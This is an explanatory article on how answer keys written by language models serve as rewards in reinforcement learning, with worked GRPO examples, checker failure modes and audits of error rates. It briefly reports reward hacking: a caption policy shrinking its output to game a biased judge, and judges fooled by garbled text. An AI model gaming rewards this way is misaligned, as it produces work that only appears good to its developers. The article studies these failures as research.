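# Reliability of question-answer pairs written by language models as training rewards

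## How does a stored answer become a training reward?

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. They then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to follow instructions and solve problems more accurately. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

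When a question has a definite answer, a program can score the model's answer by comparing it with a stored one, called the answer key, or key. Some keys come from textbooks and competitions. Developers also use a stronger language model, the generator, to write both questions and keys, but some of what it writes is wrong or ambiguous. The harm a bad pair does depends on how training uses the stored answer to change the model's parameters.

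### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and each complete attempt at a task a "rollout". For example, the policy might be asked how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:40. The stored answer is "3 hours".

The policy receives the question without the key and writes some reasoning and a final answer several times, say eight. Each token is a random draw from the computed probabilities, so the eight rollouts differ. Five may end on 3 hours, two on 2 hours and one on 4. A checker compares each final answer with the key and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The update then shifts the parameters slightly to make the five matching rollouts more probable and the other three less probable. The cycle repeats with the next questions.

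Real runs work the same way on a larger scale. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a much smaller run with model-written questions. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote about a thousand physics problems with solutions, and a seven-billion-parameter policy was trained on them with 32 rollouts per problem. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind rose from 39.4% to 54.1%.

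The checker depends on the kind of answer. For mathematics, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the key. In the physics run, the policy had to write its result as a short Python function. The checker ran that function and the generator's reference function on the same inputs, typically five sets, and gave a reward of 1 only if the outputs agreed to within one millionth every time. Where answers are too varied for fixed rules, a second language model, called a judge, can read the output and the key and decide whether they match. Developers can also attach several questions to one step of a long task and combine the scores.

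### From rewards to advantages

Training algorithms compare each reward with the policy's expected reward on that question, so a correct answer is reinforced strongly if the policy nearly always fails the question and only slightly if it nearly always solves it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a separate model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra model and uses the average reward over a group of rollouts for the same question as its estimate.

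The result is the advantage of a rollout. For k rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₖ, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₖ)) / std(r₁, …, rₖ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. (Implementations often add a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero.)

In the train example, the key is correct, so five rollouts earn 1 and three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.625. Because every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, about +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, about −1.29. The advantages are larger in size for the wrong rollouts because there are fewer of them, and the totals for the two groups are about +3.9 and −3.9. If all eight rollouts had matched the key, or none had, every reward would equal the mean, every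 advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the question at that step.

To a first approximation, the update raises or lowers the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its advantage, and clipping limits how far a single update can move the policy. In the version of GRPO that scores only outcomes, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the answer of 3 hours through two arithmetic errors that cancel out, the tokens containing those errors also get an advantage of +0.77.

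### Copying the key and scoring against it

Developers can use a stored solution more directly, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two methods by the source of the training text. SFT trains the model on prompts paired with expert responses, while reinforcement learning updates it from its own generations. SFT minimises −log π(y* | x), where x is the question, y* the stored solution and π(y* | x) the probability that the policy would write exactly that solution. Training raises this probability token by token, even if the policy would never have produced such a text unaided.

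Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over outputs that the policy itself writes, called rollouts. Training uses the stored solution only to sort these rollouts into those that match it and those that don't, so the solution's text never enters the update. The method is still similar to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* shows that the part of the GRPO update concerned with successful rollouts has the same form as an SFT update, with those rollouts in place of the expert's solution. The policy therefore learns to imitate those of its own outputs that match the stored solution.

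Under SFT, the model is trained to imitate wrong solutions in the training set just as it imitates correct ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that in reinforcement learning, a wrong label is reinforced only if the policy sometimes produces that wrong answer itself. They contrast this with supervised classification, where every wrong label feeds into the training objective.

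Developers commonly use SFT first and then reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek skipped the SFT stage for R1-Zero. Scoring is useful when the stronger model belongs to another company, because many leading models do not show their full reasoning. Developers may then have no complete solution to copy, but a final answer is enough for an answer key.

### Where verifiable rewards came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets the reward by automatically checking the model's output. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term in *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training. The established approach at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, took its rewards from a reward model, a separate network that learns from examples of human preferences to predict how good a response is. Lambert and colleagues kept the rest of the method but replaced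 the reward model with a checking function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can test.

The gains in *Tulu 3* were modest. Its 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and its 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. The idea was not wholly new, and *Tulu 3* lists earlier work that trained models on matched answers or on the results of running code. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in January 2025 by pairing rule-based rewards with GRPO on a large scale. The original 2024 version of GRPO had relied on a learned reward model. DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score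 well without being good.

The term "verifiable" somewhat overstates what the method does. The program checks that an output matches the stored answer, but it cannot check whether that answer is true.

### Three faults behind a wrong reward

A false positive is a wrong output that earns a reward, and a false negative is a right output that is denied one. An output is right here if its final answer matches the true answer to the question, even if the answer key differs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that judging only the final answer is a choice, since a developer who wants valid reasoning would also have to count a correct answer reached by flawed steps as a false positive.

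Three different faults produce these errors, and in a log of rewards they look the same.

The stored answer may be wrong. Suppose the generator miscounted and stored "2 hours" for the train journey when the correct answer is 3. Even a checker that compares answers perfectly will then reward rollouts that end on 2 hours and give no reward to those that end on 3, so one wrong stored answer produces both false positives and false negatives.

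The question may be ambiguous, with more than one defensible answer but only some of them in the key. The typical result is a false negative, in which a correct answer is marked wrong. If the train crosses into another time zone and the times are given without a zone, 3 hours and 4 hours can both be right. Physicists use two sign conventions for measuring distances in spacetime, and the choice can flip the sign of a calculated quantity, so the team behind the quantum field theory problems had the generator state its conventions wherever they mattered. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found mathematics problems with several valid answers but only one in the key.

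The checker may also misjudge an output even when the question and key are both sound. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of a fixed rule that rejects "180 minutes" because the key reads "3 hours". They ran three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. They took the keys as given, so their figures describe only the checkers. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted matched the key, but the checkers also rejected about 14% of the answers that matched.

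Many such rejections have trivial causes. Xu and colleagues, in *TinyV* (2025), list a case in which the key has spaces around the terms of "2 x" and the model's answer does not. Xin rewrote thousands of keys without changing their meaning and submitted them to four checker set-ups, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one common set-up, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause one. There were also false positives. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, which is harmless for small numbers but led it to accept 10,001 for 10,000.

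Language-model judges handle varied wording better than fixed rules do, but they tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 competition problems in which a fixed rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Huang and colleagues were also able to use empty characters or garbled text to fool judges that write out their reasoning.

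Checker errors and wrong keys need different remedies. Zhu and Kang regard checker errors as often fixable engineering problems and wrong annotations on a large scale as the persistent bottleneck. Xin's cases of full stops and line breaks fit their view of checker errors. A better checker can't correct a wrong key and only enforces the wrong answer more consistently. The two faults are harder to separate when the key is itself a program. In the physics project, one reference function returned valid results for only some of the test inputs, so correct attempts by other models failed because their code was more complete than the key's.

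### What the update optimises

The advantage formula uses only rewards, and each reward records whether the checker matched a rollout's answer to the stored answer, whether or not the stored answer is correct. If the stored answer were changed from "3 hours" to "2 hours", the same calculation would run on the same rollouts, but different ones would receive positive and negative advantages.

Gupta and Joshi make the point in general terms. An idealised analysis of GRPO shows that training raises the policy's success rate above that of the model it started from. The analysis holds for any reward that takes two values, so "success" means that the checker accepts the answer. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. When the key is correct and the checker is sound, the accepted answers are exactly the correct ones, which is why the method works as well as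 it does.

Developers cannot rely on the training scores to reveal the problem, because those scores measure the same agreement. The physics project had a similar problem with its questions. In a small number of them, the generator's conventions gave away too much of the solution. The researchers noticed this only after the reinforcement learning run had ended. When they corrected the conventions in the validation problems, the trained policy's score fell from about 60% to 54%.

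## Why let a strong model write the questions, and how do they give frequent feedback?

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because its problems come with correct answers, which most other work lacks. For example, there is no single correct set of notes on a long conversation or description of a photograph. Developers can still score such outputs indirectly by asking questions about the conversation or photograph and checking whether a reader who has only the notes or description can answer them. This often takes thousands of questions and answers, which a strong language model can write for less than a cent per pair.

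### Two shortages

Questions written by people run out quickly. LongMemEval is a benchmark that tests how well chat assistants remember past conversations. Each of its 500 questions has its own conversation of about 40 sessions, so a developer who trains on 50 conversations gets only 50 questions.

Good outputs to imitate are scarce too. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) say they moved away from SFT for image captioning because it needs large sets of captions from people or commercial models, which are expensive. In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to keep a memory of long texts, but judged that no existing model did this reliably enough to copy.

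Feedback is also scarce. *Mem-T* (Yue, Peng et al., 2026) describes agents that carry out hundreds of memory operations over about 500 conversational turns before they receive a single reward of 0 or 1. Under GRPO, that one reward sets the advantage of every token in the rollout. If an agent records the wrong flight date in the third session, handles the next forty sessions well and then fails a question about the flight, the update makes all of its actions less probable, including the good ones.

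Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMem* that a wrong final answer may come from an early omission, a later overwrite or a slip by the model that answers the question. A right answer can also hide damage to parts of the memory that the question didn't cover. Researchers call the difficulty of tracing a result to the steps that caused it the credit assignment problem. A dense reward, which gives feedback at many steps of a task, narrows down where the fault lies.

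Mem-T gets a dense reward without extra questions. As it looks for an answer, it starts several alternative searches from intermediate points, scores each point by how well the searches that branch from it turn out, and passes credit back to the operations that wrote the relevant memory entries. The reward still depends on the answer keys of the existing questions.

### MemBuilder, step by step

In *MemBuilder* (January 2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and Tencent used generated question-answer pairs to address both shortages. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to read a long dialogue one session at a time and write a memory of it. Another model later answers questions from that memory, because the full dialogue would usually be too long for it to read.

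The memory has four parts. A core block of at most 5,000 characters, which the answering model always receives, holds the user's identity, preferences and close relationships. The other three parts are searchable collections of dated events, facts about people and places in the user's life, and routines such as how the user makes coffee. After each session the policy runs four times, once per part, and writes instructions to add, update or merge entries. The average training dialogue has 48 sessions, so the policy writes 192 outputs for it.

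Shen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the policy before reinforcement learning, because an untrained Qwen3-4B often wrote instructions that a program couldn't parse, or left out required fields such as dates. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, process 50 dialogues, and trained the policy to copy its 9,600 outputs.

They then took another 50 dialogues, with about 2,400 sessions, and had Claude 4.5 Opus write five question-answer pairs for every session, 12,000 in all. Claude received the new session and the 20 stored memories most similar to it, but not the full text of the earlier sessions. Some questions concern only the new session, while others combine it with earlier ones or require reasoning about dates. Claude wrote all the pairs before training began, and the answer keys stayed fixed from then on.

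Training repeats the following steps for each session:

1. The policy receives the session and the 20 most similar stored memories, without the questions, and produces eight rollouts. Each rollout yields its own candidate version of the memory.
2. For each candidate, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answers the five questions, using entries that it retrieves from that memory.
3. GPT-4.1-mini also acts as judge and decides whether each answer agrees with the key.
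4. The share of correct answers becomes the task reward, and two adjustments turn it into the final reward.

With m questions, the task reward is

r_task = (c₁ + … + cₘ) / m

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer to question j and 0 if it doesn't. Here m is 5. The final reward is

r = V × r_task × (1 − λℓ)

V is 1 if the policy's instructions are valid and 0 otherwise, so a malformed output gets no reward, however good its content. The length penalty ℓ ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight λ of 0.8. For the core block, the penalty starts once a session adds more than 150 tokens and reaches its maximum at 400. For the other three parts, it depends on how far the amount of stored text differs from what an expert model stored, so storing far too little also lowers the reward.

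Suppose a rollout's instructions are valid, its memory supports four correct answers out of five, and its length penalty is 0.25. Its reward is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25), or 0.64. With the maximum penalty of 1, the reward would be only 0.16. Without a length penalty, the policy could raise its score by copying the whole session into memory.

Five questions also make the reward graded. With one question, eight rollouts that all support the right answer teach the policy nothing. With five, the same rollouts might have task rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If no penalties apply, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.17. The best rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73, the worst gets −1.73, and the six between them get +0.58 or −0.58. (How the averaging affects errors in the keys is a separate matter.)

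The reward still covers four outputs at once. To separate them, Shen and colleagues find which of the three searchable collections supplied the most entries during question answering and multiply the update for that collection by four. In a smaller experiment with ten dialogues, this weighting raised accuracy from 82.82% to 84.04% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between fictional people.

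The frequent feedback has two drawbacks. Because the team prepared the inputs in advance, each session is a separate exercise, and the policy doesn't face the consequences of its own earlier mistakes during training. The questions also come right after the session they concern. If the policy overwrites a useful entry in a later session, only a later question about that entry can reveal the loss.

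### What the pairs and the grading cost

Writing all 12,000 pairs cost $70, or about 0.6 cents each. Grading cost much more. One training run produced 96,000 rollouts, eight for each of 2,400 sessions in each of five epochs (passes through the training set). Each rollout was graded on five questions, which makes 480,000 gradings. GPT-4.1-mini's answers cost $461 and its judgments $120, for a total of $581. The demonstrations for SFT cost another $294. These figures cover only fees for commercial models, not the use of the team's own 32 GPUs for about 70 hours.

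Each stored answer is used in 40 gradings, eight in each of the five epochs, so a wrong answer affects grading repeatedly. Writing the pairs accounts for about a tenth of the combined cost of writing and grading, so a developer could spend several times as much on better pairs without raising the total very much.

### What MemBuilder's experiments found

To measure the quality of the memory alone, Shen and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer the test questions in every condition. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly on three benchmarks. The training dialogues all came from LongMemEval.

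| Model that writes the memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | PerLTQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 68.07 | 56.00 | 76.85 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning only | 79.31 | 62.75 | 82.19 |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT only | 81.74 | 84.25 | 91.67 |
| Qwen3-4B after both | 84.23 | 85.75 | 93.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.61 | 85.50 | 92.59 |

Most of the improvement came from copying a strong model through SFT. Reinforcement learning on the generated pairs then added a modest 1.5 to 2.5 points, which moved the policy from slightly below the model it had copied to slightly above it on all three benchmarks. Imitation alone does little to push a policy past its teacher, whereas a score based on answered questions can reward a memory that the teacher wouldn't have written.

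The team also tested whether frequent feedback matters by removing the question score from a random part of the sessions while keeping the number of epochs the same. Accuracy on LoCoMo fell steadily as the share of rewarded sessions shrank. It was 80.92% with one session in eight rewarded, lower than the 81.74% the policy had reached before reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that more question feedback helps, but weaker evidence that its frequency matters. Rewarding one session in eight also cuts the total number of gradings to an eighth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of amount. A fairer test of frequency would ask the same number of questions in both conditions, spread over the sessions in one and saved for the end in the other. The drop below the SFT result may have come from the format and length signals, which sessions without a question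 score still received. In seven of every eight sessions, the policy therefore learned to write valid entries of suitable length, whatever they said. The drop is also small, about 16 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions.

Every run drew on the same set of question-answer pairs, so none tested the effect of a different error rate. In a sample checked by humans, 92% of the stored answers were correct. The results show that training can succeed with answers of roughly that quality, but not whether, or by how much, a cleaner set would have raised the gain from reinforcement learning.

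### Scoring only the final memory

In *Mem-α*, published about four months before MemBuilder, the policy also reads a long text in pieces and writes a memory as it goes, but the questions come only after the last piece. Most of the questions come from existing datasets, so the system had much less need for a question generator. For example, Wang and colleagues joined several documents from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, into one long input and asked roughly 95 questions about it.

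Their setup bases its score on 95 questions, so the score is much more finely graded than MemBuilder's, which uses five. But every step of the rollout receives that same score, so it can't be used to identify which of the ten or so pieces the policy handled badly.

Mem-α gets its local feedback elsewhere. The reward at step t is

r_t = r₁ + r₂,ₜ + βr₃ + γr₄,ₜ

where r₁ is the question score and r₃ rewards a compact final memory, and both are the same for all steps. The other two terms differ from step to step: r₂,ₜ is the share of memory operations that ran without error, and r₄,ₜ is the share that a language-model judge considers sensible. The judge needs no answer key for this. When Wang and colleagues set γ to zero and so removed its verdicts, average performance on their validation tasks fell from 0.642 to 0.543. Frequent feedback therefore helped in this system too, although it came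 from a judge's opinion of each operation.

The compactness term needed careful tuning. Raising its weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the average memory from 7,900 tokens to 4,700, but performance dropped to 0.525. When the term is weighted heavily, the policy discards information needed to answer the questions.

*Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) also scores the final memory. The policy writes 16 versions of a memory, then answers the same set of questions from each one. Every session that helped to build a version receives that version's mean score. The team argues for asking several questions because a memory that has to serve many future questions should be judged on more than one, or the policy will learn to write for a single purpose. This argument has little to do with the timing of feedback.

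### The coverage objection

The questions a generator writes cover only part of a memory, however many there are. *DeltaMem* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to drop question scores altogether. If a session mentions a new job, a sore knee, a sister's wedding and a dislike of coriander, and the questions cover the first three, a memory that leaves out the coriander loses no reward. A memory also loses no reward for an invented entry that no question covers, apart from any length penalty. The paper also objects that the model answering the questions may fail even when the memory is good, which lowers the reward for correct work.

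Their alternative compares the whole memory with a target. A generator invents a person and a series of events, then the changes each event should make to the memory, and finally the dialogue in which those facts come up. The developers therefore have a list of what a good memory of the dialogue should contain before the generator writes it.

The reward mainly measures how closely the policy's memory matches that list. A program pairs entries from the two that have similar meanings, then gives each pair credit for the share of the target entry's keywords that appear in the policy's entry. Suppose the policy writes four new entries and the target has five. Three pairs match, with credits of 1, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Precision is 2.5/4, recall is 2.5/5, and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is about 0.56. This score makes up 80% of the reward. Every entry affects it, because missing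 entries lower recall and invented ones lower precision.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised an eight-billion-parameter version of DeltaMem from 71.04 to 75.13 on LoCoMo. This score isn't comparable with MemBuilder's 84.23%, because a weaker model answered the test questions in DeltaMem's evaluation. DeltaMem's main comparisons are with other complete memory systems, which differ in much more than their rewards, so the comparisons don't show whether a target memory is a better training signal than questions.

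A target memory is still an answer key written by a model, and because it is longer, it has more places for errors. It also assumes that there is one right list of things to remember, so a policy that records a true and useful detail missing from the list gets a lower precision score. The method also needs invented dialogues, whereas a generator can write questions about any real conversation.

Variety in the questions partly answers the objection. The policy writes its memory before anyone asks a question, so it can't tell which details will count. If the questions vary enough over thousands of sessions, the safest habit is to record whatever someone might reasonably ask about. Remembering the coriander earns no reward in one session, but food preferences come up in others. If the generator never asks about a topic such as food, however, the policy gets no reward for remembering it, and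 more questions from the same generator wouldn't change that.

TrustMem combines the two approaches by scoring the final memory with questions and having a judge inspect each update. The judge checks whether the update kept the important new information, left valid old entries intact and added nothing unsupported by the text. On the validation tasks from *Mem-α*, TrustMem averaged 66.3, against 61.9 for Mem-α. The judge covers what the questions miss, but developers then have to trust its assessments as well as the answer keys.

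### Captions that a reader can answer from

CapRL applies the question method to images. The policy, a three-billion-parameter model that can read images, must write a detailed caption. The generator, a related model with 72 billion parameters, sees the image and writes multiple-choice questions about it. A small text-only model answers them from the caption alone. The policy's reward is the share of questions the small model answers correctly, averaged over several attempts with the answer options shuffled. For a question about the colour of a frisbee, the caption helps only if it mentions the colour.

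Xing and colleagues kept about 75,000 images after filtering the questions. A question passed the filter only if a model could answer it with the image but not without it. This removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, which would give every caption the same reward.

The same work also tested having a judge look at the image and grade the caption directly, and generated questions worked clearly better. One judge gave higher grades to short captions, and the policy's captions shrank until it wrote only the word "description" after a colon. Another gave higher grades to long captions, and the policy began writing long passages that had little to do with the image. On 11 tests in which a text model answers questions from captions, the untrained policy averaged 39.9. Training with the two judges gave 38.4 and 42.5, while training with generated questions gave 48.3, equal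 to the 72-billion-parameter model's score.

Those tests closely resemble the training reward, so some of the gain may come from practice at that format. A second experiment tested the captions in a use that the reward had not measured. The team trained new image-reading models on the captions and compared them with models trained on an existing set of captions for the same images. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 59.9 with the new captions and 57.1 with the existing ones.

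CapRL also gives the best available evidence on coverage. With 20,000 training images, the average on five tests was 48.0 with one question per image and 48.5 with two or three, compared with 40.6 for the untrained policy. One question covers very little of a picture, but the policy still learned to describe pictures thoroughly, presumably because it trained on 20,000 different questions and couldn't predict any of them. MemBuilder reports a roughly similar result, with 84.04% on LoCoMo from ten dialogues and 84.23% from all fifty. In both cases the number of pairs doesn't appear to be the main limit, so developers who have to choose have a reason to prefer fewer, better pairs.

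*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video. Two models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, are given the image or clip and write the questions. The team used more than one to dilute the biases of each. Some questions about videos ask when something happens, such as when a man opens a door, so the caption has to give times as well as contents. The reward again starts from the share of questions that a text-only model answers correctly. A smaller term rewards well-formed timestamps in the right order, and another gives full marks for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072. The length term is there for the same reason as in MemBuilder: a caption that lists everything in sight is more likely to contain the answer to any given question.

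### Leaving the answer to a program

A generator doesn't have to work out the answers itself. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang et al.) introduces Ledger-QA, a task in which an agent tracks a person's spending over many conversations. A program picks dates and occasions for spending, and a strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro uses them to write a natural conversation together with a matching list of transactions and amounts. Ordinary code then produces the questions and calculates the answers from the list.

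A typical question asks for total spending over a period. No single conversation contains the answer. The code computes the total correctly, whereas a language model adding up dozens of amounts might well make a mistake. The team trained one version of its agent specifically for this task, rewarding correct answers and valid use of its tools.

Answers can still be wrong when the conversation and the list disagree. If the conversation mentions a dinner for $40 and the list records $45, the code will add up the list correctly, but the total won't match the conversation, which is the only text the agent can read. The method also works only where a program can derive the answer from structured records, so it suits sums, counts and dates much better than questions such as why someone changed jobs.

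## How often are generated pairs wrong or ambiguous, and in what ways?

Shen and colleagues had three graduate students independently check a random sample of 100 of MemBuilder's 12,000 question-answer pairs, and took the majority verdict on each. The students found 91 of the questions reasonable, meaning well formed and answerable from the conversation up to that point. They found 92 of the answers correct and 93 specific enough to answer the question. Six of the eight wrong answers had date or time errors, and the other two combined information from several sessions in ways the conversation didn't support.

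### What a sample of 100 can show

Eight errors in 100 give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true error rates that fit such a sample reasonably well, runs from about 4% to 15%. The full set could therefore contain from about 480 to 1,800 wrong keys. The team would have needed to check about 700 pairs to estimate the rate to within two percentage points.

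Shen and colleagues don't report the share of pairs that passed all three tests, but it is lower than 92%. If each failure was in a different pair, 24 pairs failed at least one test and 76% passed all three. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, only nine pairs failed and 91% passed. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of generated questions for models that search the web, gives an idea of how much overlap to expect. Its pairs passed three tests at rates of 94.2%, 90.8% and 100%, and 87.8% passed all three, which is about halfway between the lowest and highest figures that those rates allow. With the same degree of overlap, about 83% of MemBuilder's pairs would be sound, though the tests differ and this is only a guess.

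The students also disagreed fairly often. Any two of them agreed on whether an answer was correct 90.7% of the time on average, which means that the three students split two to one on 14 of the 100 answers. The majority rejected only eight answers, so in at least six of the splits the majority accepted an answer that one student rejected. If one objection were enough to reject an answer, the error rate would be between 14% and 22%. Agreement of 90.7% is not very high for this task, because two people who each approved 92% of the answers at random would agree about 85% of the time.

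Part of the disagreement may come from the questions themselves. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) is a set of generated questions, some of which include names shared by several people or things. Annotators checked 90 ambiguous and 90 unambiguous questions from it, and they agreed less about the answers to the ambiguous ones. Answers are also hard to check when the source text is long. LongMemEval's dialogues, which MemBuilder used for training, average about 115,000 tokens, and an answer key of "three museums" is correct only if no fourth museum appears anywhere in the dialogue.

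### Seven kinds of fault

*ErrEval* (2026), a method for evaluating generated questions, sorts their faults into structural, linguistic and content-related ones. Some, such as spelling mistakes, rarely change a reward, but seven kinds of fault are more serious for training. Many of the clearest examples come from LoCoMo, one of the benchmarks used to test MemBuilder, because several teams have examined its answer keys closely.

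The simplest fault is a false answer. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports a conversation in which someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives a date that fell on a Sunday. Questions about time are particularly risky because a language model can write down a date without working it out. MemBuilder's instructions to Claude call for about one in five questions to involve time calculations, date comparisons or the order of events.

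An answer can also include details that aren't in the source. Another LoCoMo key is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty", and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a search phrase for finding the picture, and no memory system receives that phrase. Keys like this arise when the writer has information that the policy lacks, or when a generator fills a gap with a plausible guess. MemBuilder's two cross-session errors probably came from guesses.

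A generator can write a wrong answer because it lacks context. Claude, for example, had only 20 stored memories of the earlier sessions. Suppose the user mentions finishing another marathon, and the 20 memories include only one of the user's two earlier marathons. If Claude writes a question about how many marathons the user has finished, it will store "two" as the answer when the right answer is three. That answer is consistent with everything Claude received, so asking Claude to check its work against the same material wouldn't reveal the error.

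The question may also lack context needed to solve it. *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on generated programming tasks, found tasks that asked for a function but never specified the input and output format. For these tasks, the system produced tests whose expected output was empty, so a program that printed nothing would pass. Li, Huang and colleagues found generated mathematics questions that left out a necessary condition or contained contradictory assumptions.

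The answer to a question with a relative date depends on when someone asks it and how the reader interprets the date. MemBuilder's instructions give "What city did I visit last month?" as an example of a good question. Suppose the session takes place on 28 March, and the user visited Rome on 10 February and Paris on 5 March. The right answer is Rome if "last month" means February, but Paris if it means the past few weeks. The same instructions require every question to include specific details such as names, dates or places, but this example seems specific and is still ambiguous. Shen and colleagues count such imprecise references among the six time errors.

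Some questions have several valid answers. Zep, a company that makes memory software, pointed out that one question in LoCoMo asks when a person went camping, although the person camped in both July and August. Another asks what John's degree might be in, and the answer key lists political science, public administration and public affairs. The memory system in *Mnemosyne* (2025) answered "Mechanical Engineering", which the judge marked wrong, although the system's developers considered it well supported by the conversation.

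A generator tends to produce questions with more than one correct answer because it starts from one fact and writes a question to fit it, without checking whether other facts fit equally well. The risk grows when developers make questions harder by blurring their details. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this deliberately so that models can't find the answer with a single web search. Its generator may replace "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century". One draft question described a politician whose institution had its headquarters in "a certain European capital", but the clues also fitted an unrelated person. The team ruled that person out by narrowing several clues, including specifying that the capital was that of a federal republic in Central Europe.

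A vague answer leaves the checker without a clear standard. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the LoCoMo key "Middle-class or wealthy" as an example. A judge could reasonably accept or reject "comfortably off". Questions that call for an opinion or a broad inference tend to have vague keys. MemBuilder's instructions forbid questions about feelings and ask for concrete facts, but seven of the 100 sampled answers were too vague. This may be because Claude had to write exactly five questions for every session, including sessions with few concrete facts.

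In the seventh fault, the answer key is correct, but the question is useless for its purpose because a model can answer it without the source. One search question in *FORT-Searcher* describes a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river, and a naval battle that led to the death of a legendary queen. The model under test suggested Cleopatra before searching.

Deng and colleagues gave a strong model 200 questions from each of seven generated sets. In 2.1% to 31.9% of its successful runs, depending on the set, the model named the answer before finding any evidence for it. Generators contribute to this problem by choosing well-known subjects. When the team stopped favouring obscure subjects in its own set, the share rose from 12.7% to 15.3%.

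### Audits of other generated training sets

Several other teams have checked questions and tasks that models wrote for training. *Agent-R²* (2026) covers office tasks, each with a planned workflow and a rubric (a list of points for grading the result). *QUEST* (2026) covers research tasks, also with rubrics. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematics questions from R-Zero, a system in which two copies of the same model take turns writing and solving questions. R-Zero doesn't use a stronger model to write the questions, so its figures show what can happen without one.

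| Audit | Material | Sample and auditor | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Questions about dialogues | 100 pairs, three graduate students | 8% wrong answers, 9% unreasonable questions, 7% vague answers |
| *X-Coder* | Programming tasks | 150 tasks, manual check | 12.7% wrong solutions, 10% poorly defined tasks |
| Deng and colleagues | Search questions accepted without repair | 50 questions, three annotators | 4% wrong answers, 6% with another valid answer, 8% ambiguous wording |
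| *Agent-R²* | Office tasks | 100 tasks, manual check | 14% of tasks only partly matched their plan, 0.2% of rubric points invalid |
| *QUEST* | Research tasks | 100 objective and 100 open-ended tasks, human annotators | 1% faulty questions |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics questions | 200 per round, GPT-5.6-Sol | 23.5% invalid in round one, 60.5% in round five |

Roughly 4% to 13% of pairs from a strong generator typically seem to have wrong answers, but the audits measure different things. QUEST's low figure comes from its final training set, after automatic filtering. Its generator also writes the rubric first and derives the question from it, which makes a mismatch between them less likely. QUEST's tasks are so detailed that checking one could take more than an hour.

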